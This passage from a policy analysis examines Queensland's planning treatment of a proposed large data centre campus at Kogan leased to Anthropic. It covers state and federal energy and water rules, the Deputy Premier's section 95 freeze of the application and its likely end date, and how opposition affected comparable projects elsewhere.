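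The state could have closed this gap quickly. It added large batteries to the list by regulation, without a new Act, and the change took effect on 12 December 2025, according to Holding Redlich's *Queensland Plugs Big Batteries into the Community Benefit and Social Impact Framework* (2025). Mondaq's *The standalone BESS now subject to Queensland's new social impact planning regime* noted that developers got one day's notice and no further formal consultation. Such short notice is hard on developers, and the state may have had good reasons to take longer over data centres, whose power and water demands differ from a battery's. But data centres were still not on the list when WDDP applied eight months later.

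### Whether the campus's batteries triggered the process

It is less clear whether the process covers the batteries in the campus's first stage. It applies to battery facilities with a maximum output of 50 megawatts or more, according to Mondaq's *Queensland plugs big batteries into the community benefit and social impact framework*. Output is the power a battery can deliver at one moment, however briefly. To keep one building's computers running through an interruption, the batteries would have to deliver at least 360 megawatts, over seven times the threshold.

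The rule also depends on whether a battery stands alone. In its December 2025 announcement, the Queensland Government (2025) described the rule as covering "large stand-alone" batteries, the kind that store power from the grid and sell it back. Queensland planning law generally treats supporting equipment, such as batteries that only protect a data centre's computers, as part of the main use of the land. The campus's batteries therefore probably did not trigger the process. The way officials handled the application supports this reading. If the battery rule had applied, the state agency would have assessed that part of the project, and WDDP would have needed an agreement with the council before applying. Instead, the application went to the council and on to public comment.

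The answer could change if Zerra DC also wanted to use its batteries to trade on the electricity market, because that would look more like a separate business on the same land.

### The state's planned framework

By November Queensland was finalising its own framework for data centres, which was expected to move approvals from councils to the state and require developers to show they had community support. The New Daily had reported on 25 August that the framework, then in development, would require a social impact assessment and an agreement with the local council, and would let data centres run on coal and gas.

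Those dates make it unlikely that opposition at Kogan prompted the rules. On 25 August the council had held the application for only nine days. The petition was new, Anthropic had not yet signed its lease, and the public comment period would not close for another 11 weeks. Queensland was also in a dispute with the federal government over national rules, and having its own rules strengthened its position. The state may have known privately that a very large campus was coming, but preparing for the campus would not mean it was responding to opponents. The local dispute could still have affected how quickly the government finished the rules or how strict they were.

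Under a framework based on the renewable energy system, Zerra DC would have had to study housing before applying, including the homes that permanent staff and indirect workers would need, which its published plans barely address. The Western Downs council would also have a clearer role, because it could openly bargain for the district while a state agency made the decision.

But a signed agreement with a council is imperfect proof of community support, because it shows only that a majority of councillors accepted the terms. Some Kogan residents complained of having to rely on the council's assurances, and a deal negotiated by the same council might not reassure them. If the state wanted better evidence, it could ask for a poll of residents or publish the draft agreement for comment before anyone signed it.

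A social impact assessment would also leave out much of what people objected to, because it deals with housing, jobs and services, while many of the Kogan complaints were about water and electricity. Bleijie's December statement set wider aims, including keeping data centres out of "people's backyards" and helping to lower power prices. But it included no limit on water use and no test for the effect on prices, and the framework would need both to meet those aims.

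New rules could apply to the Kogan application even though WDDP lodged it under the old ones. The state has a precedent in its 2025 law on wind and solar farms, which included provisions for undecided applications. Zerra DC could fairly complain about rules that changed after it applied, but the campus would take four to six years to build and would probably run for decades, which is a good reason to hold it to the newer standard.

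### The federal expectations and Anthropic's promise

The federal government published its expectations for data centre developers in March 2026. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, listed five: put Australia's national interest first, support the energy transition, use water responsibly, invest in local skills and jobs, and strengthen Australian research. According to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026), the government said it would use them to prioritise proposals, favouring those that used renewable energy and did not put pressure on power prices. The expectations are not law, but a developer that ignored them might wait longer for federal approval.

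w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* (2026) reported on 1 April that Anthropic had agreed, in a memorandum of understanding with the federal government, to follow the expectations in any future Australian operations. Anthropic signed the lease at Kogan more than five months later, so residents can point to an existing promise when they ask the company about renewable power or water.

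Governments and companies generally use memorandums of this kind to record intentions, and a resident could not expect to enforce the promise in court. Anthropic made the promise as the tenant, so Zerra DC's own duty to follow the expectations would depend on what Anthropic wrote into the lease, which is not public. Anthropic could make the promise more useful by publishing the lease's energy and water terms.

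### The plan to make data centres add renewable power

Federal and state energy ministers began work on a binding rule in May. They asked the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the electricity market's rules, how governments could force data centres to invest in renewable energy and batteries. The National Account reported that Queensland rejected the idea from the start. But its energy minister, David Janetzki, said the state wanted more detail before committing.

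On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to legally require large new data centres to be "net-generators, not net-users". They would have to pay for at least as much new renewable supply as the electricity they used, along with "firming", meaning batteries or other plant that fills in when wind and sunshine are short. When the energy ministers met on 28 July, Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the plan at every substantive vote, according to PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*. They also objected to having a national rulebook, as Stan (2026) reported in *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules*.

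Before that meeting, the Climate Council, an advocacy group, had published a YouGov poll of 1,624 Australians in which 82% agreed that new data centres should have to pay for renewable energy and storage to match their use. The group chose to publish the question, and the sample was national, so the poll is weak evidence of opinion in the Western Downs in particular. But with a majority that large, the renewable requirement was probably popular in Queensland too.

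The market commission's advice, published on 5 August, shows how the rule could work. A data centre would have to buy and surrender a certificate from a renewable generator for each megawatt-hour it used. The Kogan campus would need about 17 million certificates a year at the upper estimate of its demand. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) explains that the commission wanted separate obligations for different parts of the day. A company could then no longer cover its evening and night-time use with midday solar power. The campus could use almost 12 gigawatt-hours between 4 pm and 10 pm. If that were the peak period, Anthropic or Zerra DC would need certificates from generation in those hours.

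Certificates from existing wind and solar farms would count at first, because new farms take years to build. During that period the rule would do less to hold down prices. The commission expected the certificate system to take 12 months to set up after ministers settled the policy, and some of the other changes to take two to three years. Zerra DC wants to open its first building in 2027, so it could be running before the obligation took effect.

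The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, separately asked the commission to make data centres pay for the network upgrades they cause. Mallesons thought he would probably want the changes to cover data centres already applying for a connection. If the commission agreed, the rule could apply to the Kogan project and spare other customers some of the cost of upgrading the shared grid.

### What national cabinet settled

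Bowen said the federal government would use all its powers to impose the standards if states refused, but it was unclear whether that would work. Australian governments have mostly regulated electricity by agreement, and a federal law regulating a state's energy market would face a constitutional test, Stanciuc reported. Premier David Crisafulli told Queensland's parliament on 25 August that the state should decide its own energy mix, "not a minister in Canberra", Information Age reported. He argued that a renewable requirement would drive away investment and raise power bills.

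The two sides compromised a day later at national cabinet, the regular meeting of the prime minister and the state and territory leaders. The leaders agreed to work on "consistent mandatory standards" for data centres' use of energy, water and land, according to their statement (National Cabinet, 2026). The federal government would legislate in early 2027, and its law would add to state planning approvals without replacing them. The statement did not mention renewable energy.

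Queensland got most of what it wanted on energy. Lau (2026) reports in *Data Centre Renewable Rules Face Fresh State-Federal Clash* that Bowen later said gas could back up renewable power, and that state-owned fossil fuel generators could apply to be a data centre's main power source. But Queensland, which had opposed any national rulebook in July, agreed in August to help write one that covered water and land.

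It was still unclear whether the electricity supply would have to be new. Lawyers at Clayton Utz expected large data centres would still have to pay for new supply at least equal to their use, but with a wider choice of sources (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026, in *Nine governments, one rulebook*). If so, the rule could hold down prices at Kogan even if the new supply came from gas, though it would not hold down emissions. If an existing state-owned coal station could count, the rule would do little to hold down prices or emissions. For residents worried about their bills, whether the supply must be new matters more than the political argument over coal and renewables.

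The federal land rules would probably not stop the campus. The draft plan would keep data centres away from homes, schools and prime agricultural land, and the Kogan site is zoned for heavy industry. The finished design would also suit the water standards, since Zerra DC plans to use very little water once the buildings are running. Mansour and colleagues also expected that developers would have to pay for any extra water infrastructure their sites needed, which could help during construction.

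### The premier's pursuit of Anthropic

Crisafulli met Anthropic in the United States before announcing its lease, and presented the deal as a major coup, according to The Queenslander. The deal suited his policy of having Queensland compete for data centres by letting them use any source of power. Anthropic signed three weeks after national cabinet accepted much of that position. On 23 September he was still "firm" about powering data centres with coal and gas, as Hannam (2026) reported in *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas*.

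The deal is weak evidence that flexible energy rules attract investment. Anthropic had accepted the federal expectations in April, including the one on the energy transition, and still sought a site. In its July tender, it asked for a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2027, so quick access to the transmission network probably mattered more than permission to use coal. Other companies also seem able to accept a renewable requirement. AirTrunk, which says it matches 86% of its Australian energy use with renewables, supported the principle that large new users should help pay for new supply. Crisafulli's argument about cost is stronger, because a company that must build wind farms and storage as well as a data centre may well find another country cheaper. PV Tech reported that Anthropic's possible investment of up to A$21.6 billion in Australia depended on the regulatory environment, which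 gives his concern some support.

Despite his enthusiasm, his government did not give the campus strategic project status, and in August it removed its own power to do so. But if the state takes over data centre approvals, a government that courts companies like Anthropic will also judge their projects. Mayor Smith has the same conflict on a smaller scale. The State Assessment and Referral Agency, which decides wind and solar applications, is part of the planning department that Bleijie runs. Residents would have more reason to trust its decisions on data centres if the new rules set firm limits on water, noise and power, and kept the right to appeal to a court.

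## The order of 27 November and what caused it

Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie froze the application 16 days after public comments closed, at a point when the council was free to decide it as soon as councillors were ready. Local opposition had just become national news, but the state also had not finished its rules for data centres and wanted to keep the project, so the timing alone does not establish why he acted.

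Comments closed on 11 November. Nine days later, Reuters reported the developer's count of 598 submissions. Sean attributes the same number to Lock the Gate, a campaign group best known for fighting coal and gas projects. *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* (Howland, 2026) gives a later count of 625 out of 627.

On 26 November, the day after the federal regulator's decision, Sean called the council's vote the "stuck step" for the project. Bleijie published his direction in the Government Gazette on Friday 27 November, and most of the news coverage came the following Monday.

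### What the federal regulator decided

The federal decision, which Howland and AAP called an environmental approval, was only a finding that the campus was unlikely to have a significant impact on anything the federal environment Act protects. The campus therefore needed no full assessment. A finding of this kind normally carries no conditions.

The question was narrow, which makes it less surprising that it was answered in two months, even for a A$32 billion project. The campus's cost and electricity use had little bearing on the answer, and a working cattle feedlot probably has little native habitat left. Critics treated the speed as a sign of carelessness.

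This check did not cover most of the objectors' concerns, including noise, power prices, rents and traffic. The Act's special provision for water applies only to coal mines and unconventional gas, so the regulator did not have to ask where the builders would get 522 kilolitres a day. Greenhouse emissions alone do not trigger a federal assessment. The council was left to consider all of these matters.

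Howland reported that Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace Australia Pacific called the outcome "frankly absurd" because the campus would use more energy than six million homes. That figure is too high for the plan before the council. At the south-east Queensland household benchmark, six million homes use about 30 terawatt-hours a year, while the upper estimate for the four-building campus is 17 terawatt-hours.

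The claim roughly matches the same article's maximum demand figure of 3.24 gigawatts, if the campus drew that much every hour of the year. That figure probably describes the six-building version, since it is six times the 540-megawatt rating of the first stage's substation. Rafalowicz had better support for his statement that Australia had no national law to manage data centres, and he wanted a moratorium until it had one.

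Howland also reported that Zerra DC had not ruled out building its own gas power station on the site. This would add noise, emissions and possibly water use, and the developer would probably need further permission for it. The finding of 25 November would not obviously cover such a large addition.

### What the direction does

Bleijie used section 95 of Queensland's Planning Act, which lets the planning minister tell a council not to decide an application for a stated period of at least 20 business days. He set the period at 60 business days. The minister can use this power only if a matter involves, or is likely to involve, a state interest, and must give reasons but does not have to consult anyone first.

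According to The Queenslander, the direction said the freeze would allow further assessment of the project's economic and environmental impact against the state interest. It called the campus "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental impacts, and mentioned electricity supply and water security.

The formal process stops during the freeze, and the council cannot approve or refuse the application. Section 95 does not prevent council staff from reading the submissions, talking to Zerra DC or working out possible conditions in the meantime. When the freeze ends, the process resumes from where it stopped, with the council still in charge.

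A call-in would take the decision away from the council, because the minister takes over the decision-making process from the local government, according to *An alternative way to challenge development*, a fact sheet from the environmental law centre EDO. The Queensland Government's *Ministerial call-ins* states that the power is used "only in exceptional circumstances".

Howland (2026) reported in *State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park* that the pause was to let the state consider a call-in. The state may well be doing so, but the Act requires every direction of this kind to state that the minister may call in the application, so that wording is poor evidence of what Bleijie intends.

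The freeze also sets a deadline for Bleijie. A minister can ordinarily call in an application even after the council has decided it, but because Bleijie ordered a hold, he can call this one in only until the hold ends. He could not step in after a later council decision.

### When the freeze ends

The freeze should end on Wednesday 10 March 2027. Under Queensland planning law, business days exclude weekends, public holidays and the period from 20 December to 5 January. Counting from Monday 30 November, there are 15 business days before the Christmas break and 45 after it, with Australia Day excluded. The council's process would restart on 11 March. Without the Christmas exclusion, the sixtieth business day would be 25 February.

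The Queenslander's phrases "60-day freeze" and "two-month stay" are therefore misleading. Sixty calendar days would have ended on 26 January, about six weeks before the actual end date. Anyone planning to write to the minister or the council has longer than those reports suggest.

### What can follow

| Next step | Who would decide the application | What it would mean for objectors |
|---|---|---|
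| The freeze runs out | The council | They keep their right to appeal, and the minister can no longer call it in |
| A further direction | The council, on terms the minister sets | They should keep their right to appeal |
| A call-in | The minister | They can comment on the proposed call-in, but generally cannot appeal the merits of the decision |
| New state rules take effect | Probably a state agency | Their rights depend on how the rules treat undecided applications |

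In a further direction, Bleijie could order the council to decide by a set date, to include particular conditions in any approval, or to give preliminary approval to all or part of the project. He could, for instance, require a cap on water use and leave the rest to the council. The Act does not expressly rule out a second hold, although a developer that had already waited three months might challenge one.

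Before a call-in, the minister has to notify the council, the developer and the submitters he knows of, then consider their comments. If he allowed 20 business days for comments, he would have to send the notices by about 10 February to finish in time. After a call-in, he could consider anything he thought relevant. He would have 30 business days to decide once any remaining steps were complete, or 50 if he extended the period. A call-in on the last day of the freeze could lead to a decision as late as the end of May.

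Whether the data centre is assessed under new rules depends on when the state finishes its framework and whether the framework covers applications already lodged. A regulation could be ready before the freeze ends, but a new Act would be harder to pass in that time because parliament would have to debate it early in the year.

Bleijie has used this power before, and the results do not suggest that a freeze leads to refusal. In January 2025 he froze three wind farm applications for four months, including Bungaban, which is partly in the Western Downs. The Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices* records that he ended the hold on Bungaban after seven weeks by ordering a decision within 20 business days. A month later he gave a similar order for a second wind farm, Wongalee. Bungaban was then approved with conditions, according to the Queensland Government's *Report to the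 Legislative Assembly*.

But in May 2025 he also used a call-in to refuse the Moonlight Range wind farm near Rockhampton, which the state had already approved. Objectors at Kogan could reasonably hope for the same result, although his government was far more sceptical of wind farms than it is of data centres.

### Who welcomed the freeze

Western Downs Says Pause welcomed the order, which gave the group some of what it had asked for. Angela Prenzler's complaint about missing legislation would still need an answer by 10 March, and the federal government does not plan to introduce its data centre law until early 2027.

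Mayor Andrew Smith also backed the state. The Queenslander quoted his statement that "our community deserves confidence that the right questions have been asked". He wanted "appropriate solutions" before anyone made a decision, which suggests he still thinks the problems can be solved. The order also helps the council, because it no longer has to choose straight away between several hundred submitters and a project its mayor has promoted.

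Zerra DC and Anthropic have less obvious reasons to welcome a delay. The earliest restart leaves less than ten months to obtain approval, get through any appeals and finish the first building by the end of 2027. In its July tender, Anthropic asked for a gigawatt by then, which is now very unlikely at Kogan. But criticising the minister who may decide the application would be unwise, and a state approval might be more secure than one from a council with no data centre standards.

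Constantin reported that the companies' joint statement called the campus "a complex and significant project", the same phrase the direction uses. The Queenslander's report quotes nobody who opposed the freeze. Greenpeace criticised the federal decision before the freeze became news, and a moratorium on new approvals would go much further than a hold on one application.

### Whether the backlash caused it

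Some news reports present the order as a response to the community. A caption in The Queenslander states that community concern prompted the review. Le Monde Informatique's *Le projet de centre de données d'Anthropic suspendu face aux inquiétudes locales* (2026) cites the project's energy and water needs, residents' opposition and the lack of a suitable framework as causes. These are journalists' explanations, and Bleijie's statement, as The Queenslander quoted it, mentions neither the submissions nor the petition.

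The order's timing gives the backlash theory some support. On 16 September, when the state was already preparing its framework, the premier celebrated Anthropic's lease in parliament and the government did not freeze the application. By late November, the government had hundreds of objections and a large petition to consider. But a freeze was not urgent in September, because the comment period was still open and the council could not yet decide the application.

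The Reuters report probably didn't prompt the order. Before the 2025 wind farm order, Bleijie received a briefing note, a preliminary assessment by his department and a draft of the Gazette notice, according to the Report to the Legislative Assembly. Officials could have prepared similar papers for Kogan in the seven days after Reuters published, but they had probably started earlier. They could also have followed the submissions on the council's register without waiting for the news.

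The direction's wording is weaker evidence of what caused it than it appears. The wind farm order, the Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), uses the phrase "complex and significant" almost word for word and also refers to social, economic and environmental impacts. The wind farm applications did not require public notification, so Bleijie had used nearly the same language for projects without a formal comment period.

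Electricity supply and water security are more telling, because the order applied them specifically to Kogan and they match two of the objectors' main concerns. However, any official considering a 1.44-gigawatt campus in a dry district would think of power and water anyway. The quoted reasons do not mention housing, noise or roads, which Zerra DC had accepted as reasonable concerns, though "social" impacts could include them. Bleijie's own statement added "data sovereignty" (which country controls the data), an issue that hardly featured in the local dispute.

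The unfinished framework is the better-documented reason. Constantin, citing Reuters, reported that the pause gives the state time to complete it. There is a close precedent in wind farms, where Bleijie froze applications to consider how the state should assess them and later brought in stricter rules for the industry. The federal timetable added some pressure, because a state government that wanted to set its own terms had good reason to finish them before the federal government legislated. Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland* warned that federal requirements would effectively become the main limit on how data centres in the state buy power.

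If the framework were the only reason, Bleijie might also have frozen other data centre applications, but the reports of the order mention only Kogan. That could mean the opposition made a difference. However, the campus is so much larger than most data centres that the state could reasonably have treated it separately even without the opposition.

Bleijie acted in November because the council might otherwise have decided the application first. The comment period was over, and the regulator's finding on 25 November meant that no federal environmental assessment would delay the project. A vote was not necessarily imminent, since Mayor Smith had said there was no deadline. But a section 95 hold works only on an undecided application. If the council had approved the campus, Bleijie would have had to let the approval stand or call it in, and calling it in would have been awkward because the premier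 had courted the company.

The government also still wanted data centres. In August Crisafulli had launched a bid to attract more investment in them, The New Daily reported, and Bleijie said in his statement on the freeze that Queensland was "open for business". The backlash could still have been a cause, because a government that likes a project may delay it rather than let a council refuse it or approve it on terms that objectors could challenge in court.

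The unfinished framework would probably have been enough to cause a pause once the council was able to decide. The opposition probably made the government more willing to order one, and it made doing so less politically risky, since hardly anyone was publicly asking for a quick approval. The opposition is much less likely to have changed the government's view of whether the campus should go ahead.

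Better evidence should appear in 2027. The Planning Act requires Bleijie to give parliament a report within 14 sitting days of the order, explaining what he considered. The department's briefing would be especially useful if it dates from before 11 November or discusses the submissions. But the report may be late. The equivalent 2025 report, on the wind farm order, mentions a direction from 4 April, so the government finished it at least 11 weeks after that order.

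### What happened to projects elsewhere

Public opposition had already helped to stop data centres in other states. GreenSquare, a Sydney company, planned a A$1.1 billion centre at Hazelmere, 15 kilometres east of central Perth. Information Age reported that the local council received nearly 1,900 submissions, most of them opposed to the project. That was about three times as many as at Kogan. GreenSquare withdrew its application soon after council staff recommended refusal.

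The staff's reason was that the centre's 88 diesel generators would be unacceptably loud across a wide residential area during a power failure, even though such failures would be rare and short. The number of objections may have made the council look harder, but the formal case was based on a specific planning problem. If Kogan needs as many generators for its size as a comparable Sydney proposal, it could have over a thousand, but it has far fewer neighbours. The council would therefore learn more from a noise study than from another few hundred submissions.

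Goodman, a large industrial property developer, faced a similar problem with Project Mars in the Sydney suburb of Lane Cove. The deputy mayor, Rochelle Flood, told a Senate inquiry on 22 September that the site was about 16 metres from the nearest home and 160 metres from a primary school. A Goodman manager said homes were about 20 metres away, although the company had previously said 50. Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026) reported that Goodman expected to decide the project's future by the end of the year. Constantin reported that Goodman scrapped a A$1.2 billion Sydney centre in September after fierce local opposition. If that was Project Mars, the company cancelled it within about a week of the hearing.

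These cases show that opposition can stop a data centre, but they are an imperfect guide to Kogan. The developers at Hazelmere and in Sydney withdrew, whereas at Kogan Zerra DC has not withdrawn its application and a state minister ordered the delay. The abandoned projects were also close to homes and schools. News coverage can make opposition look more effective than it is, because data centres that go ahead despite complaints attract less attention. Information Age's report on Hazelmere mentions one undecided case, an A$5 billion AirTrunk centre in Western Sydney that nearby residents and schools have questioned.

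At the Senate inquiry in September, well before Bleijie's order, Lane Cove and Wingecarribee councils in New South Wales and four Melbourne councils called for a moratorium until national regulations were in place. Other councils said they did not oppose data centres. Bleijie's freeze resembles that moratorium, but it applies to only one site and has an end date. It probably seemed less drastic in November because councils elsewhere had already asked for much more.

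Business groups were pushing in the other direction. The Business Council of Australia warned in October that investment in data centres would increasingly go overseas without clear and nationally consistent rules, according to The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). The Business Council said developers already consulted communities effectively, and it wanted decisions to stay with existing state and local council processes. A one-off freeze during an assessment creates the kind of uncertainty investors dislike, although a clear state framework at the end of it could partly meet the Business Council's request.

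Ignoring opposition had also become expensive for investors. On 21 October, shares in the data centre operator NextDC fell by more than 40% after the network company Jemena paused work on power lines for NextDC's main Melbourne site because of community opposition. Even a government that cared only about investment would have had a reason to deal with the objections at Kogan before construction began.
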